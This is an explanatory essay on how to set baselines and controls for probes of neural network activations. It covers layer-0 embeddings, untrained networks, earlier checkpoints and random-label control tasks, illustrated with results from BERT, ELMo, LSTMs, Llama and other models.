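The most common mistake with this baseline is to use the layer 0 vector at the probe's position without checking what information it contains. In a left-to-right model, the last token's vector at layer 20 can contain information from the whole prompt, while its vector at layer 0 represents only that token.

If every prompt ends with a question mark, the layer-0 vector at the last position is the same vector $e$ for every example. The probe's output, $\sigma(w^\top e + b)$, is then also the same for every example, so on balanced data the probe scores exactly 50%, even if every positive prompt begins with the word "positive". This almost always happens with chat models, because their software ends each prompt with the same marker before the model replies. The resulting curve starts at chance and rises steeply, like Leung's curve for negated sentiment,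 but here the starting point carries no information about the data.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, report both versions of the baseline. They trained probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy, on several open models. To keep shallow features out, they had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts on the same template, one with the concept and one without. On Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's layer-0 vector scored close to 50% for all four concepts, as they had expected. When they averaged the embeddings over all tokens instead, the layer-0 probe for ambition scored 87%.

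The sentences were matched in structure but not in vocabulary. In Abdelwahab and colleagues' example pair, the ambitious speaker "aims" to "reach" a million followers, while the other only "needs" the followers to see something. A classifier that adds up word scores can rely heavily on such verbs to distinguish the two speakers.

The last-token probe for ambition scored 81% at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. The layer 15 score is about 41 points above the last-token baseline but only 4 points above the averaged-embedding baseline. With some 2,400 test examples, a 4-point gain is probably more than noise. Comparing averages with averages might show a slightly larger gain, since averages outscored last-token vectors at most layers, but most of the apparent 41-point gain still disappears.

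The jump from 50% to 81% in a single layer probably occurs simply because attention brings information about the earlier words to the last position. Attention that weighted all earlier tokens equally would bring something close to their average. A last-token curve therefore reflects both the arrival of this information and anything later layers compute from it. Only a baseline that already has all the words can separate the two.

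Abdelwahab and colleagues cite another experiment as evidence that their probes detect more than a bag of words. They ran the probes on 32-sentence stories in which the concept appears only in the two sentences that join the paragraphs. At layer 13, the last-token probe's output rose during those sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all vectors did not show this pattern. Because both probes read layer 13, the result shows that averaging a whole story dilutes a brief signal, but it does not compare layer 13 with layer 0. One could make that comparison by averaging the embeddings of only the latest sentence, which would also exclude the earlier ones.

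A fair baseline gives the probe the same words that the representation could have drawn on.

| The probe reads | Layer 0 at the same place holds | Fair layer-0 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all tokens | Every word, without order | The same average |
| The last token in a left-to-right model | One token, often the same in every prompt | The average over the whole prompt |
| One word in a left-to-right model | That word | That word's embedding joined to those of the words before it |
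| One word in a model that reads both ways, such as BERT | That word | That word's embedding joined to those of its neighbours on both sides |

Even the fair baselines don't make full use of the text. Averaging the embeddings loses word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" become identical. Joining the embeddings end to end keeps the order, but a 50-token prompt in Llama-3-8B then becomes a vector of 204,800 numbers, far too many to fit a probe reliably on a few thousand examples. Averaging is the usual compromise, so a probe may beat the baseline only because it has access to word order.

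### Embeddings are already trained

Training shapes the embedding table, so an embedding at layer 0 can hold facts that the input itself doesn't show, even though the network hasn't yet processed the input.

Embeddings carry information about spelling, for example, even though a language model receives the token "peace" as an arbitrary number that doesn't show its first letter, and rarely sees the letters separately. In a 2022 study, Kaushal and Mahowald trained small neural networks to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter, with F1 scores from 0.83 to 0.94 on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. MW and JB got nearly the same results with linear probes in a post on the forum LessWrong. For the first letter, they trained one probe per letter and picked the letter whose probe direction lay closest to the embedding. This was right for about 98.7% of tokens, while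 GPT-J gave the right letter for about 96.7% when prompted. They scored their probes on all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, so the 98.7% may include tokens from the probes' training data.

A model may have learned a property even when a probe does equally well at layer 0 and a later layer. The tie means the layers after the embedding table did not make the property easier to read. In Leung's plain-sentiment experiment, Gemma had learned during training that "glorious" and "wonderful" are similar, and the probe read that similarity directly from the embedding table.

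To measure how well the words alone predict the label, the researcher has to replace the embeddings with vectors that contain no learned facts. One option is one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Averaging them over a prompt gives the word counts divided by the prompt's length, so a probe on these averages is the word-count classifier from the text-only baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for its task of distinguishing sentences whose moral content depends on how words combine. On that task, probes on averaged activations have to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

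Another option is to give each token a fixed random vector, which also identifies only the token but uses fewer dimensions. On Leung's test adjectives, either substitute should score about 50%, because a word that never occurred in training has no learned weight and no known neighbours. A researcher who used only one-hot vectors would have seen 50% accuracy at the input and 100% at layer 1, and might have concluded that Gemma's first layer computes sentiment. The layer doesn't have to, because the trained embeddings already encode it.

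Fixed word vectors from a separate model are a third substitute. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses them in place of activations to rerun published analyses that found properties of the world in language models. It cites a 2021 result that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. Where language models do outperform fixed vectors, the study separates their advantage in sorting items into coarse groups, such as countries or centuries, from their advantage in ordering items within a group. Richer word associations could explain much of the advantage in sorting, but a real map or timeline would need the ordering within groups.

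Fixed vectors also help with names that the tokenizer splits. If a city's name takes three tokens, layer 0 has three vectors for fragments and none for the whole name. A probe for the city's country could then improve after layer 0 simply because later layers have put the name back together. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when models received text split into single characters, their hidden states came to encode the ordinary whole-word tokens, with recovery scores of 51 to 97 out of 100 at the best layer, depending on the model and dataset. A fixed vector for the whole name tests whether this kind of recovery explains the probe's improvement.

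### Adding the neighbouring words

Many probes read the vector of a single word in a sentence, for example to predict its part of speech. Researchers used to argue that such a probe cannot compute relations between words, because its input is only one vector at a time, so any grammatical information it finds must already be in that vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested how much of the sentence one vector contains. They had a probe use a word's vector to predict the word one, two or three places away, out of 8,282 possible words.

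| Word to be named | BERT, layer 0 | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 6–12% | 62.3% (layer 3) |
| Previous word | 6–12% | 51.2% (layer 2) |
| Two places away | 6–12% | 24.2% (layer 6) |
| Three places away | about 6% | 14.7% (layer 5) |

A probe on a single vector from layer 3 of BERT can often identify the next word in the sentence. It could learn that a word between "the" and "of" is usually a noun, even if BERT does not represent nouns at all. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. Higher accuracy than at layer 0 does not refute this hypothesis, because the layer 0 vector at that position contains no information about the neighbouring words.

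The obvious response is to give the baseline the neighbours as well. For word $i$ and a window of $k$ words on each side, its input is

$$[\,e_{i-k};\ \dots;\ e_i;\ \dots;\ e_{i+k}\,]$$

where the semicolons mean that the vectors are joined end to end. If this baseline ties with layer 6, the probe at layer 6 may have used nothing but nearby words. Zhao and colleagues' parse-tree probe is a case where the window matters. Its label at each word depends on how that word groups with the one before and the one after, but at layer 0 the probe sees neither neighbour. Part of its 20-point gain could come from having those two words at hand. A window of one word on each side would show how large that part is.

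Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any baseline can settle whether a network represents linguistic structure. A network might outperform the window baseline only because it stores more of the sentence, or stores the same words in a form that is easier to use. They conclude that probe scores show how helpful a representation's features are for learning a task, and that claims about linguistic structure go beyond the evidence. This is a fair objection to the claim that BERT represents syntax as linguists describe it, but it doesn't undermine the more modest claim that the layers made a label easier to extract than it was from the nearby words.

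### How long the words stay readable

The baseline would matter less if the network discarded word identity after a few layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a probe's accuracy at identifying a word from that word's vector in BERT is highest at layer 0, at about 85%, and falls steadily until layer 11.

The decline is less simple in newer models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. Each probe mapped a token's vector at some layer back towards the embedding table and picked the closest entry. The probes identified tokens very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Their accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end, where the vectors increasingly serve to predict the next token.

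The middle-layer vectors still depended on which words the sentences shared, even though a linear probe could no longer identify each word reliably. Rizwan and colleagues also compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that reuses most of its words but means something else, such as one about closed pizza boxes instead of open ones. The models placed the original closer to the sentence with the different meaning most often at about the depth where the token probes did worst.

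Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a search algorithm can also recover the words. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reconstructed ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2, getting 66.9% exactly right, and 97.5% when the search considered more candidate tokens at each step.

An uneven course like the one in Llama and Gemma can distort an accuracy-by-layer curve. Suppose a probe for the topic of a text scores 95% at layer 0, 88% at layer 14 and 94% at layer 24. Someone who looked only at the second half of the network would see a six-point rise and might conclude that the later layers compute the topic. But layer 24 is a point below layer 0, and the rise may only reflect words becoming easier to decode again. Researchers should therefore always measure the gain from layer 0. Plotting a token-identity probe on the same axes shows whether the two curves dip and recover together.

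## Untrained networks and earlier checkpoints as controls

A gain over layer 0 shows that the layers made a label easier to read, but untrained layers can do that too. To claim that the network learned to do it, a researcher needs an untrained control, which is the same probe trained on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the claim is about a late stage of training, such as the one that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, the researcher needs to compare against the checkpoint from just before that stage.

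### Why random layers help a probe

A random layer scrambles its input without destroying it. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ can read a label from a vector $x$, and a layer multiplies $x$ by a random square matrix $W$. Such a matrix has an inverse with probability one, so

$$w'^\top (Wx) = w^\top x \qquad\text{for}\qquad w' = (W^{-1})^\top w$$

A probe with weights $w'$ makes the same predictions from the layer's output as the old probe made from its input. With limited data, those weights may be harder to find, because $W$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. Probing is even easier in a transformer, because each block adds its output to an intact copy of its input.

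Scrambling explains why a probe's score can stay nearly as high after random layers. For the score to rise, the layers also have to mix tokens. Attention gives position $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is a match score that the network computes from its weights. With random weights of the usual size, the match scores are close to zero, so each of the $T$ visible positions gets a weight of about $1/T$, and every vector has a scrambled average of the words so far added to it.

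An untrained network can help a probe with grammar by mixing information about neighbouring words into each word's vector. After one random attention layer, the vector for "bank" contains some information about "the" in "the bank closed" and about "they" in "they bank online". The probe can then learn from its labels that "the" goes with nouns and "they" with verbs. That rule comes entirely from the probe's training data, since the network provides only the information about the neighbouring word.

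### Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs on four tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, and kept one LSTM untrained for comparison. LSTMs are an older architecture that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running state. The untrained network's weights were uniform random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can memorise combinations of words more easily than a linear probe.

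The probe predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45, and its supertag, out of 1,327, in newspaper text. A supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours, for instance whether a verb takes an object. As a text-only baseline, Zhang and Bowman gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data. They repeated everything with 10% and 1% of that data. The language model below is a pair of LSTMs, one reading forwards and one backwards, trained on a million sentences.

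| Accuracy (%) | Supertags, all data | 10% | 1% | Part of speech, all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Random LSTM, layer 0 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 |
| Random LSTM, layer 1 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Language model, best layer | 92.5 | 89.4 | 82.8 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 93.8 |

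With all the data, the probe on the language model beats the lookup table by 20.9 points on supertags. The probe on the untrained, random LSTM beats it by 13.8 points, about two thirds as much. On part of speech, the margins are 6.5 points for the language model and 3.8 for the random LSTM. Someone who compared the language model only with layer 0 would attribute all 20.9 points on supertags to training.

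When the probe trains on only 1% of the data, a few hundred sentences, the random LSTM falls below the lookup table on both labels, while the language model loses 10 points on supertags and less than 3 on part of speech. As the data shrinks, the gap between the two networks on supertags grows from 7 points to 12 and then to 22, although neither network has changed. The share of the score explained by the network's training therefore depends on how much data the probe gets, so studies should plot the untrained control's score against the number of probe training examples.

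Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising word combinations. A hidden state in a random LSTM might store the neighbouring words well enough for the probe to recognise them, and with tens of thousands of labelled sentences the probe could learn which tags go with which combinations. With only a few hundred sentences, most combinations in the test set would be new to it. To check, they trained probes to use a single hidden state to identify a word some steps away, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Every trained LSTM did worse at this than the untrained ones.

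So the trained language model's vectors hold less information about which words are nearby than the untrained network's do, but they still predict grammatical tags better. This advantage can't come from a better record of the neighbouring words, which was the concern Kunz and Kuhlmann later raised about BERT. Training has added information to the vectors that a list of nearby words does not supply.

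In the same tables, part of speech was easier to read from the first layer than from the second in nearly all the trained networks and in the untrained one. A pattern across layers can therefore come from the architecture, just as a high score can. The tables also show that a forward-only language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 84.9% on supertags, below the random LSTM's 85.4%. But the random LSTM had access to the words on both sides and the forward model only to those on the left, so this comparison, like the one with the embedding-only baseline, doesn't isolate the effect of training.

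### Running the control

The researcher keeps the data, the split, the probe, the layer and the pooling, and replaces the network by $B$ random copies. Her estimate of what training contributed at layer $\ell$ is

$$L_\ell = \mathrm{score}(\text{trained},\ell) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathrm{score}(\text{random copy } b,\ell)$$

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) defines information as "decodable" if a linear probe can extract it from a frozen model, and as "emergent" from pre-training only if the model also outperforms a random network of the same architecture.

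One random copy of a network is often too few. Zhang and Bowman's two random copies differed by 0.1 points on supertags with all the data, but their dataset was large. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average. In the worst case, one copy scored 0.857 and another 0.741. A trained network may therefore beat a single random copy by two points only because that copy happened to score low.

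With enough copies, the comparison becomes a significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study in which the standard analysis found activity in a dead fish, treats random networks as the null hypothesis for probes and uses 100 copies in one of its experiments. The usual estimate for such a test is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \mathrm{score}_b \ge \mathrm{score}_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

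so if none of 100 copies reaches the trained network's score, $p = 1/101 \approx 0.01$. This only shows that the trained network differs from random ones. The size of $L_\ell$ matters more, since with a large test set a gap of half a point can pass.

### What to randomise

"Random weights" can mean several things, and what a trained network's lead over the control shows depends on which is used. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared several variants on Pythia, a family of open language models. Shuffling the weights is another option.

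| Variant | What it preserves | What a higher score for the normal trained network shows |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw all weights, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Architecture, token identity, size of the weights | Training helped, in the embeddings or in the layers |
| Redraw all weights except the embedding tables | The above, plus what the embeddings learned | Training the layers helped |
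| Use the real starting weights ("step 0") | Architecture and initialisation | Training helped, though perhaps partly by changing the size of the weights |
| Shuffle the values within each weight matrix | Every weight value, in the wrong place | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Keep the trained weights, but give each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector | Length and position | The score depends on the words |

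Unlike the other rows, the last row keeps the trained network and changes its input. A word such as "dog" gets a different vector each time it appears, so the input doesn't show which words are in the text. A probe that still beats chance must be using something else, such as the length of the text.

Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing all other weights is the clearest test of whether the layers learned something. Hewitt and Liang used this idea in 2019, when they ran ELMo's trained embeddings through an LSTM with random weights.

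Heap and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders rather than probes. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples, then checked how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random Pythia models scored about as well as those from trained ones, and only the variant with fresh random inputs stayed near chance.

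Heap and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to probes as well. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists a few active features, $D$ assigns each feature a direction and $\varepsilon$ is noise. After multiplication by a random matrix,

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

which has the same form with new directions. Whatever sparse structure the words had is still there for an autoencoder to find. Their toy experiments suggest that random layers with a nonlinearity may even sharpen it, though they leave open which effect explains the main result.

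Each feature in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, at every depth, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Training had changed the representation in a way that the standard score could not detect, and a probe's accuracy can miss such changes too.

### Two controls with opposite results

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that designs drug molecules by choosing a sequence of chemical reactions. The network receives each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. Linear probes on 32,054 molecules predicted a standard measure of drug-likeness with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for the same probes on an untrained copy. Across eleven properties, training raised $R^2$ by at most 0.036, and the untrained copy scored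 very slightly higher for molecular size.

Without this control, another result in the study would have looked like evidence that the network had learned chemistry. Under an ordinary random split, a baseline using standard chemical descriptors beat the network at predicting drug-likeness, 0.612 to 0.586. When the test set contained only molecules whose core structure never occurred in training, the baseline fell to 0.568 and the network's score hardly changed, as one would hope if the network had learned something general. But the untrained copy matched the trained network under the random split, so it might well match it here too. A S and colleagues did not run the untrained control on the harder split, and they used only one random initialisation throughout. Training clearly had some effect, as they point out, because only the trained network generates good molecules, but these probes can't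 detect what that effect was.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, got the opposite result. They gave language models single words and recorded only whether each coordinate of the activations was positive or negative. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they used counting, without fitting a probe, to look for coordinates whose sign separates the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. In three trained models, nearly every concept had at least one coordinate above their threshold of 0.75. With random weights, only 0, 0 and 11 of the 175 concepts did.

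The difference lies mostly in the labels. Drug-likeness is a function of a molecule's atoms and bonds, which are given in the network's input. A token's number in the vocabulary doesn't indicate that an otter is an animal, so a random network's activations don't either. Only training on text can bring the representations of otters and beavers close together.

This control randomised the embeddings along with everything else, so it shows that training mattered but not which part of the network learned the concepts. Nalagatla and colleagues' other results suggest that the learning was largely in the embeddings. Combining the signs of many coordinates in the trained embeddings alone identified concept words with an AUROC of at least 0.995, which left the later layers almost no room to improve. Random layers on top of trained embeddings would probably have scored much higher than the fully random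 networks did.

### Earlier checkpoints

A random network is the wrong comparison for a claim about one stage of training. Suppose a probe on a chat model detects whether a request is harmful, and someone credits the model's safety training. A random network would score lower, but so it would if the model had picked up the distinction years of text earlier, from reading the internet. The earlier-checkpoint control runs the same probe on the model as it was before safety training:

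$$C_\ell = \mathrm{score}(\text{after the stage},\ell) - \mathrm{score}(\text{before the stage},\ell)$$

Developers of some open models publish the intermediate versions, which makes earlier checkpoints easy to use as controls. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used the four public versions of OLMo-2-7B: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, and the models after two later stages that reward preferred or correct answers. The probes decoded information set up earlier in the prompt. Their accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after fine-tuning, then levelled off. The model itself failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 cases before fine-tuning, 58 after it, and 49 and 48 after the two later stages.

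According to the study, the jump does not establish that fine-tuning created the representation, because the base model may have held the same information in a form that is harder for the probe to read. The stages also differ in both data and objectives, so the jump does not show which of these mattered. In a separate run of reinforcement learning on code, the model's recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps while the probe's accuracy showed no trend, so the two do not always change together.

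An experimenter can refit the probe on each checkpoint, as in that study, to test whether the label is still readable in any direction, or carry one probe over unchanged to test whether it is readable in the same direction. One can also compare the directions of two refitted probes by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and typically within about 0.02 of zero for two random directions with 4,096 coordinates.

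*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions found by probes that detect whether a model is being tested, using the base model and three successive post-training stages. The directions from the post-training stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with them in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. The study concludes that post-training stabilises a direction that was already there. The results are consistent with that, but if test prompts use particular words, the probes could also be reading those words before and after post-training, which rarely changes the embeddings much. A text-only baseline on the same prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

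A transfer test can't reveal a moderate loss of information when probe scores are near the maximum. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes for a text's authorship on base models and applied them to post-trained ones, where they still worked on the text's tokens. But in 89% of the comparisons on textbook summaries, the probes scored at their ceiling. The study therefore relies mainly on short chats, where the largest loss was also small.

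A before-and-after comparison has another weakness, which *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) brings out. The study gave models extra training with added material about concepts, and part of speech became easier to read in their later layers. It became easier to read in matched models that had the same further training without the added material, too. Measured against the base model alone, the new material would have got the credit for an effect of further training in general. The better estimate subtracts the change in the matched run:

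$$(\text{treated, after} - \text{before}) - (\text{matched, after} - \text{before})$$

Sometimes comparison with an earlier checkpoint shows that later training did not change how easily a probe can read a feature. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to read the carried digit in arithmetic problems and found that, at each layer, accuracy was similar after fine-tuning and after the full post-training that followed.

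The same method can show when a property becomes readable during pre-training if it is applied to checkpoints saved along the way. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* ran one probing procedure on a series of these checkpoints with two datasets of moral sentences, one in which single words reveal the label and one in which only the combination of words does. The labels in the two datasets became readable about 4,000 training steps apart. Only the dataset differed between the two runs, so a change in the probe can't explain the gap.

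### Exclusive-ors and the limits of a rising curve

Even an XOR label, like the one in Leung's experiment with negated adjectives, needs an untrained control. A rise to 100% means that the layers have combined the two words, but random layers can combine them too.

Let $a$ and $n$ be 0 or 1, depending on whether each feature is present. Take any neuron whose output $f$ depends on both. On the four possible combinations, its output is

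$$f = \alpha + \beta a + \gamma n + \delta\,an, \qquad \delta = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

If $\delta$ is not zero, solving for $an$ and substituting it into the earlier formula for the label gives

$$y = a + n - 2an = a + n - \frac{2}{\delta}\,(f - \alpha - \beta a - \gamma n)$$

The XOR is now a weighted sum of $a$, $n$ and $f$, so a linear probe can compute it. The common ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0,\, ua + vn + c)$. With random $u$, $v$ and $c$, $\delta$ is nonzero whenever the neuron is on for some of the four combinations of $a$ and $n$ and off for others. A network with thousands of random neurons will contain many like this. The probe may still fail on real text, since $\delta$ can be small relative to the rest of the activations, and its size has to be measured experimentally.

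This question was central to a debate on LessWrong. The 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes probes on LLaMA-2-13B that could read the XOR of two features even when combining them had no evident use. This was puzzling because $N$ features have about $2^N$ possible XORs, far more than any network could learn to store.

Some commenters thought the XORs were a by-product. A model packs many features into the same neurons and attention heads, so it will represent one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can pick up that difference. If so, the effect should fade for combinations of three or more features, which would resolve the $2^N$ problem. Others thought the XORs might be useful. Early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will use, so it could help to compute many and discard most of them.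 One commenter compared this to reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a random network fixed and train only a classifier on its outputs. Zhang and Bowman had described their own probing method in the same terms.

The evidence in the thread was mixed. One commenter tried to replicate the result on another model and got above 90% accuracy on each of two features but at most 75% on their XOR, a score a classifier can reach without any representation of the XOR. Another commenter reported that probes on the small model Pythia-70M beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

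An untrained control can narrow down why the XOR is present but can't settle it. The post's rerun on a copy of LLaMA with shuffled weights is the right kind of test. If a probe recovers the XOR as well from the shuffled network as from the original, the architecture is enough to explain it. If the probe recovers it only from the trained network, training is responsible, but the XOR could still be a side effect of features that training squeezed together. Testing whether the model uses the XOR requires an intervention.

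Controls on small datasets can also score below chance. Some probes in the thread scored well below 50% on a yes-or-no label, though a probe that can't read the label would be expected to score about 50%. The cause was probably how the data had been split. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If four of the true ones and two of the false ones land in the training set, the probe learns to associate "India" with true, but three of the four statements left for testing are false. A control score well below chance is usually a sign of a small, carefully balanced dataset, and using a larger dataset or independently drawn test data should bring the score back to about 50%.

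### Is a random network a fair comparison?

One objection to the untrained control is that it is too strict. A random network can preserve more information about its input than a trained one, as the neighbouring-word test showed, and a probe with plenty of data can use that information to score highly. The trained network may therefore have learned a great deal and still only match the untrained network's score.

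A tie between the trained and untrained networks, like a tie with the input text, only removes the evidence that the trained network learned to compute the property. Giving the probe less training data sometimes separates the two networks, as it did for Zhang and Bowman, but not always. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* found that random networks equalled or beat pre-trained ones for three of six models on sleep stages and three of six on emotions, and that cutting the labels to a tenth gave pre-training no consistent advantage.

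The opposite complaint is that a random network is too easy to beat, because bad random weights damage the input. In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicted places' locations from their names, keeping Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomising its layers. The random layers lowered $R^2$, to about 0.38 at the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better. A trained network can outperform random layers just by passing the embeddings through unchanged. Studies that report a lead over random layers should therefore also report the gain over layer 0. If the trained network beats the random one but only matches its own embeddings, its layers have preserved the property without adding to it.

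The damage random layers do depends on the size of their weights. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) varies that size by drawing each block's weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ while keeping the trained embeddings. The default for these architectures is $\sigma = 0.02$, but trained weights can have a quite different scale. Heap and colleagues found that randomly redrawn networks whose weights matched the trained weights in size resembled the trained network more closely than the network at its real starting weights did. Matching the size is a stricter control than using step 0, and running both shows how much of the trained network's lead depends on scale alone.

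## Control labels and the capacity of the probe

Besides training a probe on an untrained network with the original labels, a researcher can train one on the trained network with random labels. This tests the probe itself, which also learns and, with enough weights, can fit labels unrelated to any structure in the representation.

### How a probe can fit arbitrary labels

Take $n$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each and write them as the rows of a matrix $H$, with an extra column of ones for the constant $b$. If $n \le d+1$ and the rows are linearly independent, which usually holds when the texts differ enough, then

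$$H\begin{pmatrix} w \\ b \end{pmatrix} = y$$

has a solution for every list of labels $y \in \{-1,+1\}^n$. A probe with those weights gets every training example right, even if the labels came from coin flips.

The models in Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) have vectors of 768 to 4,096 coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples in general position. Cover's counting theorem (1965) shows that for $n$ such examples with $d$ coordinates each, half of all possible labellings are still linearly separable when $n = 2(d+1)$, which is 8,194 here. When $n$ is somewhat smaller, nearly all of them are.

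Testing on held-out examples exposes most of this memorisation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. On training data, 591 of these probes ranked the right answer in their top ten guesses at least 95% of the time. On test data, 165 of the 591 ranked it in the top ten at least half the time, and the other 426 did so less than one time in ten. The paper describes this gap as the one that control tasks were designed to detect, but the test data revealed it without any control labels.

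Control tasks are needed when memorised answers carry over to the test set. In part-of-speech tagging, the test sentences are new but most of their words are not. A probe that has memorised "dog, noun" and "the, article" will do well on these sentences, so held-out accuracy is not enough to tell whether the probe has memorised words or read a grammatical property from the representation.

### Hewitt and Liang's control task

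*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise in this way by giving it a task that it can solve only by memorising words. The paper includes a version of this task for part of speech.

1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word, in the corpus.
2. For each word type $v$, draw a random label $C(v)$ from the 45 real tags, using each tag as often as it occurs in the real data.
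3. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever its context. A sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ gets the labels $C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)$.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations with these labels, and score it on the held-out sentences.

If "crane" draws the label "adverb", it is an adverb in sentences about birds and in sentences about building sites. Nothing in grammar or meaning predicts the label, so the probe has to work out from the vector which word it is looking at and recall that word's label. Words that never occurred in training can only be guessed. If a share $q$ of the test occurrences are of word types that occurred in training, the best possible control accuracy is

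$$q + (1-q)\cdot \text{chance}$$

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{acc}(\text{real task}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{control task})$$

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo on about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text. The probes with a hidden layer had 1,000 hidden units, except in the last row.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
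|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. A probe that can learn an arbitrary mapping from words to tags this well might have learned part of the real tagging the same way, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Even the linear probe memorises a great deal, because a modest number of common words makes up most of any text.

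Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced performance on the real task. Smaller training sets and stronger penalties on large weights also worked at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

The two kinds of probe also made different errors. The probe with a hidden layer often labeled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate cues, the word's plural-looking ending and its being a proper noun, into a distinction that was not present in ELMo's vectors.

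For a label that depends on two words, the control needs a different rule. In one task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control randomly assigned each word type a fixed choice of parent, either the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

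### Two layers of ELMo and an untrained network

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare representations. They ran the same probes on ELMo's two contextual layers and on an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's trained embeddings. The control accuracies below follow from the other two columns.

| Representation | Real tags, linear probe (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity, linear | Selectivity, one hidden layer |
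|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 8.8 |

Probes on ELMo's layer 2 are less accurate than probes on layer 1 and barely more accurate than probes on random weights, but they are the most selective of the three. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on layer 2 have less access to word identity, so their accuracy must come from something that ELMo learned about language.

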